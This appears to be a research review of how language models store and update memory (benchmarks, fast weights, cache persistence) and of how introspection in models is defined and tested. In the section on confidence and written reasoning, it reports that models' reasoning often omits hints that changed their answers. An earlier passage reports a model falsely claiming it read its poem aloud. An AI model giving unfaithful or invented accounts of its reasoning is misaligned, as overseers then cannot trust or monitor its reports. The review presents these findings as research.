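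In August 2024, annotators typed short versions of the LongMemEval benchmark's chat histories into ChatGPT. Running GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, while GPT-4o scored 92% when it read the whole history at once. A common error was overwriting important information as the conversation went on. By 2026, published scores for memory systems on the benchmark ranged from 68% to 85%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). But updates in LongMemEval involve at most two sessions, as *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the systems handle facts that change many times.

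Hu and colleagues test updates more heavily in MemoryAgentBench. They give a system a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and tell it that the newest statement counts. Some questions need one fact, and others a chain of several. In their 2026 results for the longest list, about 262,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini read the text directly and answered 78% of the single-fact questions and 28% of the chained ones. MemGPT, running on the older GPT-4o-mini, answered 28% and 3%.

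In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found two problems with treating these scores as evidence that models can't forget. They wrote a simple program, with no language model, that recognizes 35 sentence patterns and keeps the latest statement about each fact. It correctly answered 80.25% of all 800 questions, including those on shorter lists, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 75.0%. Most of the test therefore requires accurate bookkeeping more than judgment about what to forget.

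The answer key also seems to conflict with the instructions in 67 cases. One list first gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, an Italian city, but the official answer to a chained question is New Delhi. Such cases make up 34 of the 100 chained questions on the longest list. A system that followed the rule perfectly would therefore score only about 66% there, so it is fairer to compare GPT-5-mini's 28% with 66% than with 100%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp identified these cases with their own program and don't claim that every official answer is wrong.

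STALE, by Chao and colleagues, tests how models handle updates that are only implied. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an old fact and a later remark that undermines it, within a history of up to 150,000 tokens. The researchers ask the model whether the old fact is still true, then make a request that assumes it is, and finally make one where a good answer depends on the new situation. For the user with the broken leg, these could be "Does she still cycle to work?", "Plan the maintenance for her daily bike" and "Suggest a commute for this week." The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers, averaged over both types of scenario.

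| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini often recognized that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but usually went along with a request that assumed it was still true. CUPMEM greatly reduced that error but did much worse than Gemini on practical requests, so better notes don't fully make up for a weaker model. Chao and colleagues designed both CUPMEM and the test, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier.

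Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the expected conclusion is that the user has moved. A trip to Arizona would explain the scorpion equally well, so a careful assistant might ask which it was. Human experts reviewed all the scenarios. Even so, failing to draw such a conclusion is less serious than recommending a bicycle to someone with a broken leg.

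LightMem, an existing memory system, often finds the relevant notes but fails to update them or use them correctly. While building its memory, it searched for related notes and found the old fact in 60.5% of cases, but judged only 3.3% of those old notes to need an update. When researchers asked it direct questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but still answered 56.1% of those cases incorrectly. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 13 configurations of memory systems. When a system failed, the evidence it needed was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing.

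*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a successor to LongMemEval, tests what agents learn about the websites they work on instead of what users tell them. Wu, Ji and colleagues recorded web agents working on shopping, forum and office sites, and wrote 451 questions about what an experienced colleague would know. The histories run to as many as 115 million tokens. A model without them answered 1.3% of the questions correctly. The best system, which stored the histories as files and had a coding agent search them, scored 72.5% but took about two minutes per question. It scored lowest, below 50%, on questions about the sites' recurring pitfalls.

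### What the scores measure

Most of these scores measure record persistence together with retrieval and reading. In LongMemEval, every answer is a fact that someone stated in the conversation. None of the tests measures state persistence, since a system can delete its cache after each session and still get full marks.

Hu and colleagues test something closer to behavioral persistence by showing a system labeled examples and then having it label new sentences. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% when it read the examples directly, 67.6% with MemGPT and 32.4% with Mem0, another memory system. So notes can preserve part of what the model learned from examples, but some systems lose most of it. STALE's practical requests also test behavior, though only through what the model writes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) presents a stricter test, MERIT, in which an agent has to act on the latest value and is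 scored on the final state of a simulated world.

None of these scores measures autobiographical persistence. In LongMemEval-V2, agents running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini produced the histories, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini searched them, and Qwen3.5-9B answered the questions. The answers could be correct without any of these models treating the histories as its own past. A test of this would need to mix an agent's records with similar records from other agents and check whether it acts only on the promises in its own. A perfect score would still show only that the agent uses the ownership labels correctly.

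## Memory written inside the network while it runs

Stored notes affect a model only after software puts them back into the context window. Some networks instead store what they read in fast weights, parameters that change during reading according to a rule learned in training. The other weights, called slow weights, stay fixed after training. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such networks in 1992, and several recent designs build on the idea.

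### One gradient step per token

The simplest fast-weight memory is a matrix S. For each token, slow weights produce a key k and a value v, as in attention. A transformer would add both to its growing cache. A fast-weight network changes S, so that multiplying S by k gives a result closer to v. One common way to do this is the delta rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + η(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the memory returns for the key before the update. The bracket is therefore the error of recall, and η sets the size of the correction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Nested Learning*, derive the rule as one step of gradient descent on the loss

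L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and subtracting η times the gradient from S gives the delta rule. So the network does a small amount of training on every token it processes.

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so S has two numbers. S starts at (0, 0), and η is 1.

1. The network stores 5 under the key (1, 0). The memory returned 0 for this key, so the error is 5 and S becomes (5, 0).
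2. It stores 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns 3 for this key, so the error is −2 and S becomes (5, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6).
3. The second key now correctly returns 1, but the first returns 3.8 instead of 5.

The keys have a dot product of 0.6, so the second update changes what the first key returns by −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. Catastrophic interference in ordinary weights follows the same formula, but here it happens within a single text. The matrix could store both items exactly, since (5, −2.5) would return 5 and 1. Replay would bring S closer to that solution, but the network reads each token only once. Size also becomes a limit as items are added, because if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can avoid overlapping with one another.

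The delta rule is good at replacing outdated values. If S is (5, 0) and the network stores 7 under the key (1, 0), S becomes (7, 0), erasing the 5. A transformer would keep both entries in its cache. With the simpler rule in Gershman and colleagues' key-value memory, which only adds products, looking up (1, 0) would return 12.

### Titans

The memory can also be a small neural network whose weights, called fast weights, are updated by gradient descent while the model is in use. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, trace this method, test-time training, to Sun and colleagues. An inner loop updates the fast weights as the model reads a text, so that they recall values from keys. An outer loop, which is ordinary training, adjusts the slow weights that produce the keys and values, and also the fast weights' starting values. Only the inner loop continues after training.

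Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine such a memory with attention. Their design has three parts:

- The core is attention over a limited stretch of text.
- The long-term memory is a small MLP whose weights change as the model reads.
- The persistent memory is a set of learned vectors that the model places before every input. They are the same for every text, so despite the name they carry nothing from one session to the next.

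Writing M for the weights of the long-term memory and U for the running update, the rule is

Uₜ = βₜUₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

where ℓ is the squared error of recall for the current token. The network computes α, β and η afresh from each token. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory recalls the value badly, and they compare this to people's better memory for unexpected events.

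The β term is momentum, which continues an update over later tokens. Suppose a key should return 5, and the first update raises its recall from 0 to 2. If β is 0.5, α is 0 and the next two tokens cause no errors, momentum alone raises recall to 3 and then to 3.5. Momentum is meant to help the model store what follows a surprising moment, even if what follows is less surprising. The α term sets how much of the existing memory is erased at each update, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

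To read from the memory, the model passes a query through the MLP without changing its weights. The team tested three ways of joining the memory to attention:

- Memory as context: the model splits the text into segments. For each one, it retrieves vectors from the memory, places them in front of the segment and applies attention to both. The result then updates the memory.
- Memory as a gate: the memory and sliding-window attention process the text side by side, and a gate combines their outputs.
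- Memory as a layer: the memory processes the text first and passes its output to sliding-window attention.

The first two versions, with 760 million parameters, averaged 52.5% on eight language tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. In one test with a single fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text, memory as context scored 95.2% and the memory without attention scored 80.6%. Three earlier designs with fixed-size memories, including the original test-time training model, scored 0. This comparison did not include an ordinary transformer.

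On its own, without attention, the memory scored 92.7% on a long-context test. Its score fell to 87.1% without momentum, to 85.6% without forgetting, and to 85.3% when a matrix replaced the MLP.

### Independent tests of Titans

The original Titans paper was released without code and didn't specify several details, such as the number of attention heads and whether predictions come from every segment or only the last. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version and tried several plausible interpretations of the description.

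The memory helped in their tests, but the full model did not always beat simpler ones. It filled in missing words in news articles with 5.5% accuracy, compared with 5.2% without the memory and 5.6% for a standard model. In film recommendation, scored by how high the right film ranked, the memory raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the standard model's 0.45. On a forecasting task from the original paper, the memory alone did slightly better than two rival models but did not match the published results. The texts had at most 512 tokens, so these experiments do not test the claims about very long contexts.

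Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from new articles. After 50 passes, performance had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suggest the frozen weights kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. The experiment tested whether memory updates improve the model's general performance on its task, not its recall of earlier parts of the same text. The result is evidence against treating Titans as a way to keep learning after release.

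Waide and Lieck tested recall more directly, using the memory-as-a-layer version in a simulated task where an agent receives a list of up to ten instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. When each instruction came with a number that was later used as its cue, the agent made no mistakes. When the agent received only a signal to begin, it lost 5.6 to 5.8 points for mistakes on a ten-item list, compared with 9 for guessing. The memory had stored the instructions, but the agent could reliably recall their order only when the cue resembled something stored with each item.

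After training with waits of up to 100 steps, the best version remained perfect at waits of up to 175 steps and then declined. In one successful run, the forgetting gate was about 0.3, which would leave only 0.056% of an item after 21 updates. Momentum kept the item available by continuing to write it. Waide and Lieck think interference is the main limit on longer waits, because the memory changes at every update even when nothing is worth storing. As support, they cite another design that changes only one slot at a time and still worked after a million steps, though on a simpler task.

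### Parts that change at different rates

In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in every new token, while the MLP weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding parts that update at rates between these two extremes. It describes a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own data and update interval.

The continuum memory system replaces the usual single MLP block with a chain of blocks, which the later work on sleep phases also uses. Each block adds up its gradients over a fixed interval, then updates its weights. With intervals of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, the blocks would update 32, 8 and 2 times over a text of 16,384 tokens. A slower block may still hold information that a faster one has overwritten.

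Their second idea is a module that alters its own update rule. In Titans, slow weights determine the keys, the values, the step size and the rate of forgetting. In the new module, each of these comes from its own small memory, which also changes as the model reads. Each memory also produces its own target, so the module partly determines what it will learn next. The form of the equation and the matrix that produces queries stay fixed, but the numbers that go into the equation change. This self-modification does not show whether the module also represents itself.

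Hope, the full architecture, feeds the output of this self-modifying module into the chain of blocks. A variant called Hope-Attention replaces the module with ordinary attention. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Behrouz and colleagues hid items in 16,000 tokens of text.

| Task | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
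| Find a number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Find a long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Find one item among many similar ones | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope improves on Titans in every task except the first, where both score perfectly. But both do far worse than the transformer on tasks with many similar items, as the delta rule example suggests. Hope-Attention scores about the same as the transformer except on the passkey task, so the chain of blocks adds little to attention on these tasks.

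Hope does better on tasks that depend on updating a running state. It perfectly recognized strings with an even number of letters, as did an LSTM, a much older recurrent design, while the transformer scored 0. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on general language tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. After fine-tuning, it answered questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens, while Titans' performance fell quickly beyond 1 million. The team warns that small models, including Hope, can do much worse on this test without fine-tuning.

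The team also converted existing Llama 3 models by giving their MLP blocks different update rates and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models were better than the comparison methods at learning new categories of text one after another. In the Manchu and Kalamang test, a version with three added levels did almost as well as an ordinary model that had learned each language separately.

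These results come from the designers, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In 2026, Chen and colleagues applied some of the same ideas to a frozen Llama model with 1 billion parameters that several simulated organizations trained together. The organizations share the rules for updating memory but keep its contents private. Chen and colleagues report better retrieval from long texts and competitive results on short questions. But they use a delta-rule matrix without the self-modifying module, so their work does not test Hope as a whole.

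### A cache that outlives its text

Ordinary transformers can also hold information that is no longer in their visible text. Software can limit memory use by keeping only the most recent entries in the key-value cache. This deletes the keys and values of older tokens but leaves the entries for later tokens unchanged.

Those later entries may depend on the deleted token. Suppose the window holds two tokens and the first of three has just left. Layer 2's key and value at position 2 come from h(1,2), which layer 1 computed while it still had access to token 1. Position 3 can therefore get information about token 1 from position 2. If the software recomputes everything from only tokens 2 and 3, layer 1 no longer has access to token 1, and h(1,2) is different.

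The 512 visible tokens aren't enough to rebuild the original cache, because conversations that begin differently can end in the same 512 tokens and still leave different caches. Someone with the full text could rebuild the cache by processing the text again and deleting entries in the same order. Without the full text, the cache is a separate memory, because it can hold information about the earlier conversation that the visible tokens don't.

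DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models can use this information. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, kept only 512 positions in the cache, and asked for the code. With four possible answers, guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a control, the researchers recomputed the cache from the last 512 tokens.

Once the models could no longer read the code's own cache entry, their scores varied widely. With the code one token out of reach, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 32%, Qwen2.5 3B 47%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B 100%. When the code had a longer introduction, Mistral still scored 89% and Glimmer 96% eight tokens later, but Llama had fallen to 56% and the Qwen models were close to chance.

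The cache can also preserve what a visible token meant. When the code was still in the window but most of the sentence introducing it had gone, the models averaged 95.8% with the retained cache and 40.2% with the recomputed one. The retained entries for the code were computed while the text identifying it as secret was still in the window.

In the hardest test, an instruction said that the code would follow a certain marker. At least 512 filler tokens separated the instruction from the marker, and the code itself later left the cache. Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance. Glimmer and Mistral both use sliding-window attention in their published designs, and training with it may have led them to pass information forward. The five models differ in many other ways, so DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models to test this explanation.

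Choosing among four answers requires only two bits of information, so these scores don't show that the model retains much of the deleted text. Information can move at most one window length per layer unless the model writes it out again, so a model with 32 layers and a 512-token window can carry it roughly 16,000 tokens.

### Saving, capacity and source

All these designs keep the size of the stored state fixed, however long the text. They differ in what happens to it between sessions.

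| Design | After the session |
|---|---|
| Delta-rule matrix | Chen and colleagues' system starts each sequence from zero |
| Titans | Waide and Lieck's version returns to a learned starting state for each episode |
| Hope | One version resets each faster block when its context ends; slower blocks could in principle keep their changes |
| Sliding-window cache | The state disappears unless software saves it |

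Behrouz and colleagues say in *Nested Learning* that what a model learns through test-time training does not persist once its context is gone. The mathematics doesn't require this, since software could save the changed fast weights to disk and load them into the next session, as long as the slow weights were the same. This would give a model state persistence without any stored text. But the user couldn't read or correct such a memory as easily as a page of notes, and any interference would carry over to later sessions.

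A saved state could be large, but its size would be fixed. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes 32 MiB at 2 bytes per number, so a model with one matrix in each of 32 layers would need 1 GiB per user. Llama 3 8B's cache reaches 1 GiB after 8,192 tokens. Each matrix could hold at most 4,096 keys without overlap, and real keys would overlap well before that.

The update rules don't record when or how the network learned an item. In the earlier example, the memory ended as (3.8, −1.6). Storing 3.8 under (1, 0) and −1.6 under (0, 1) would leave the same numbers, so nobody could tell from the memory which writes had produced it. In Hope, an item that survives only in a slow block is probably older, but this dates it only very roughly. The rules also process a user's statement, a web page and the model's own output in the same way.

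If the text supplies a date or a speaker's name, a network can store it as part of the content, and position signals in the input can help in the same way. Waide and Lieck's agent needed such cues to recall the order of its instructions. Without them, fast weights work more like semantic memory than episodic memory, because they can return a fact without the occasion on which the network learned it.

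## What introspection means and how it is tested

Introspection means reporting one's own internal states through a process that depends on those states. Fast weights, the residual stream and the key-value cache can all affect what a network writes next, even if the network cannot report what they contain. Language models learn from many human self-descriptions, so they can produce convincing reports even without such a process. Researchers disagree about what kind of process is enough for introspection.

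### Four definitions

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately lightweight definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. One of the paper's examples fails this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants, then described its creative process and said it had read the poem aloud several times. The model had no way to do that and was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

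Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but this isn't introspection in any ordinary sense. Song and colleagues say that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. This is one way to define privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack.

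Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already produced.
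- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state itself, for example as "a thought about love", before or while it reports it.

The last criterion excludes a case that meets the other three. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because of the stimulation, without having registered anything about its own state.

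In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that introspection requires privileged access and second-order computation. Access is privileged when the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. Second-order computation uses representations of other internal states, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can use the values in its memory and also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer layer uses internal states, but that doesn't show that the model represents them as its own.

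### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to four self-reports. Some verdicts come from the researchers, and others come from applying their wording to cases they don't discuss.

| Self-report | Causal link | Advantage over outsiders | Lindsey's criteria | Privileged and second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model infers its sampling temperature from its own text | Yes | No | No, it fails internality | No, the text is enough |
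| A sentiment classifier reports that its internal state is "positive" | Yes | No | No, it translates the state directly into a word | No, the input is enough |
| A rule prints "altered" when a vector's length passes a threshold | Yes | Depends on what outsiders can measure | No, it doesn't represent the state as a state | No, it isn't second-order |
| A model says it is a transformer because it learned this in training | No | No | No, it fails grounding | No, this is public knowledge |

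The threshold rule is the hardest case. Suppose that tampering with a model's activations makes a certain vector longer, and a simple circuit makes the model say "my activations were altered" whenever that length exceeds 120. The report could be accurate, causally dependent on the state and independent of earlier output. Lindsey says he doesn't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions that require an extra step, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. He argues that to answer "yes", the model must have somehow represented the fact that it noticed one. But the threshold rule would also produce the right answer.

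Singh and colleagues therefore argue that accurate reports can't establish whether a model introspects. They suggest looking for a feature that responds to different kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing doubt. Researchers would also have to separate the feature from whatever triggers it. For the threshold rule, they could make the vector long without tampering, or tamper without changing its length. Singh and colleagues consider even this evidence open to challenge, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

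A report can also be accurate because it has the same cause as the state it describes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes this concern to Morris and Plunkett and describes their example of a model that forms a parallel structure which happens to coincide with the target state. In that case, changing the state alone would not change the report, so an experimenter has to intervene on the state to rule this out.

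### Estimating the sampling temperature

The sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of token is. The software divides every token's score z by the temperature T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the likelier one has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 79% at 1.5. The software applies temperature after the last layer, so temperature can affect later computation only by changing which tokens are drawn.

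Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept these as minimal cases of introspection, because the temperature affected the style and the model reasoned from the style to its answer. They present the two cases as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

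They also asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response, because earlier turns, like the forged diary, might have come from a different instance.

Song and colleagues tested how reliably GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models report their own temperature setting. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

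They then used the sentences written at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above to compare self-reports with other models' judgments. Each model was given the original request and the sentence, and judged its own sentences and those of the other three models. Neither the self-reports nor the other models' judgments were more accurate than guessing, and the self-reports were no better than the other models' judgments.

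The instruction to be factual or crazy partly explains the low accuracy, since it pushed the answer in one direction at every temperature. But a model with privileged access should have been able to judge the temperature regardless of style. Unlike an outsider, it could in principle compare each token drawn with the probabilities it had computed. At a low temperature, nearly every token should match its top prediction, even in a crazy sentence. These results give no sign that the models made this comparison.

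### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found better evidence of privileged access. They asked models to predict a property of their answer to a prompt without first writing the answer. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response would be "u". They checked each prediction by running the prompt separately.

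Llama 3.1 70B was finetuned on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o was finetuned on 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior. The experiment was then repeated with the roles reversed. The table shows each model's accuracy on kinds of task that weren't included in the finetuning.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
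| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage held in both directions, so a difference in general ability can't explain it. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%. Before this training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behavior only 32.6% of the time, about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the behavior of a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself. They finetuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on memorized facts about its earlier answers, its predictions would have matched the old behavior more often than the new.

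Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers, as it would when answering the original prompt, and later layers could then extract the second letter. A person asked for the second letter of the French capital can do the same by thinking of "Paris", without considering their own mind.

Self-simulation would explain why the models failed on longer responses. When asked to predict the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A model can compute a word internally before it reports one of its letters, but it probably can't do this for a whole story. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o on a simpler question, whether Llama would change its answer when a user challenged it. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time,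 and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Singh and colleagues hold that self-simulation satisfies privileged access but not second-order computation, because the model extracts the property from an ordinary computation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing introspection by looking for computation shared by a model's decision and its self-report. Self-simulation could also pass this test, so shared computation would show that a report is grounded but not that it is second-order.

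Song and colleagues cite the self-prediction results as evidence of privileged access, but their own definition seems to exclude them. An outsider who can prompt the model could give it "Near the summits of Mount" and read the second letter of the answer. This takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict that letter, and is much more reliable. Whether a model has privileged access therefore depends on whether the outsider may run the model or only read about its behavior.

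In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report how they weigh different considerations. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which apartment to pick. Each person weighed five features, with randomly chosen weights that never appeared in the training data. In a separate context, the models had to state the weights. Their reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices, compared with about 0 for models without the finetuning. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for imaginary people not included in that training.

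The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense, or inferred them from their earlier choices, which were in another context. But finetuning might have stored knowledge about the preferences along with the preferences. The models would then be recalling a fact about themselves from long-term memory, as they recall that Canberra is the capital of Australia, instead of monitoring a decision.

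### Neurofeedback and its controls

In neurofeedback, people see a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to control it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to language models. Their monitoring task works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on sentences that describe moral or immoral actions and record its residual stream.
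2. They choose a direction w in the residual stream. It can be one that separates moral from immoral sentences, or one along which the activations vary a lot.
3. They compute w·h for each sentence's activation h and use the result to label the sentence 0 or 1.
4. The model reads a series of labeled sentences and has to label a new one.

The models did better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations. But the labels may be predictable from the sentences alone. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" differ in meaning, and a model can learn to label such sentences without any information about its activations.

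Singh and colleagues ran two controls on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the first, they shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so the direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. In the second, they used the directions of greatest variation and trained simple classifiers on the average of each sentence's token embeddings, which no layer has processed yet. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the models.

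The classifiers show that the task doesn't require privileged access, although the models might still have used it. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence against privileged access, because a random direction may just be hard to learn. Ji-An and colleagues point out that animals also learn to control a signal more easily if it follows the usual patterns of their brain activity. They add that neurofeedback experiments usually take hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change, while their models had only the examples in the context window.

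The same problem affects a study of conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false evidence, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favored each answer, sorted the results into three levels and asked the models to name the level. Llama 3 70B named the correct level for the true answer 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", without the false evidence, and it was right 50% of the time. It may have relied on how common the names are, since models learn more about common names.

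Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations by producing sentences that matched a label. If the label stood for kindness, for example, a model could succeed by writing a kind sentence, which needs no access to its activations. In one version, the researchers replaced the output with a fixed sentence, but the activations could still reflect the sentence the model had been planning to write.

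*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests designed to remove these shortcuts. Four Llama and Qwen models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 based on its activations. It was told to maximize the score but not what the score measured. In one condition, the score rewarded activations associated with, for example, positive sentiment. In another it rewarded the opposite, and in a third it was random.

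The sentiment measure often rose in all three conditions, so a rise alone wasn't evidence of control. In 45 of 120 tests, the measure differed significantly between the two opposite rewards in the expected direction. That is more than chance would produce, but the differences were all smaller than half a standard deviation, and most came from one dataset and one model. The two rewards also give a model different scores to read, and a run of high scores could shift its activations toward positive sentiment without deliberate control.

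A fixed sentence also tests only one kind of control. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to raise a score. A model could learn from the conversation which sentences score well, use its activations to choose a sentence, or change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. Aoki and colleagues tested only the third. If another model writes the sentences, the model being tested can't use its own activations to choose them, which helps separate the explanations.

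The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. The self-prediction results support the claim that it is possible on some tasks, at least if the outsider can't run the model. The neurofeedback results so far add little support.

### Confidence and written reasoning

A model's stated confidence in an answer is a claim about the model itself that is easy to check. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't write out extended reasoning. On six datasets, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

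Good calibration doesn't require introspection. Some questions look hard to anyone, and a model could learn to express less confidence about obscure topics. According to research by Asher Koriat that Singh and colleagues cite, people may also judge how well they will remember something by how familiar it feels, not by inspecting the memory itself. A reasoning model can tell from its own text that it changed its answer twice, but any other reader could tell this too.

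Binder and colleagues suggest testing confidence the same way as self-prediction, by checking whether a model predicts which of its answers are correct better than another model trained on those answers. They cite an early study that did this, with mixed but generally positive results. Their own calibration test instead measured how accurately a model predicts the probability of each of its answers. If it names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behavior. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so they didn't show how likely the others were.

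Models can also monitor themselves by reading their own reasoning text. Under the lightweight definition, a conclusion drawn from this text can count as introspection, but Lindsey's internality criterion excludes it. The text may omit what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

One test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor chose B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The percentages may differ for newer models.

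A model's written reasoning can include intermediate results that its answer depends on, as in the number routine that reasoning models passed, and still leave out another cause of the answer. If the model relies on that reasoning to explain its choice, its explanation may leave out the same cause.

### Confabulation in people

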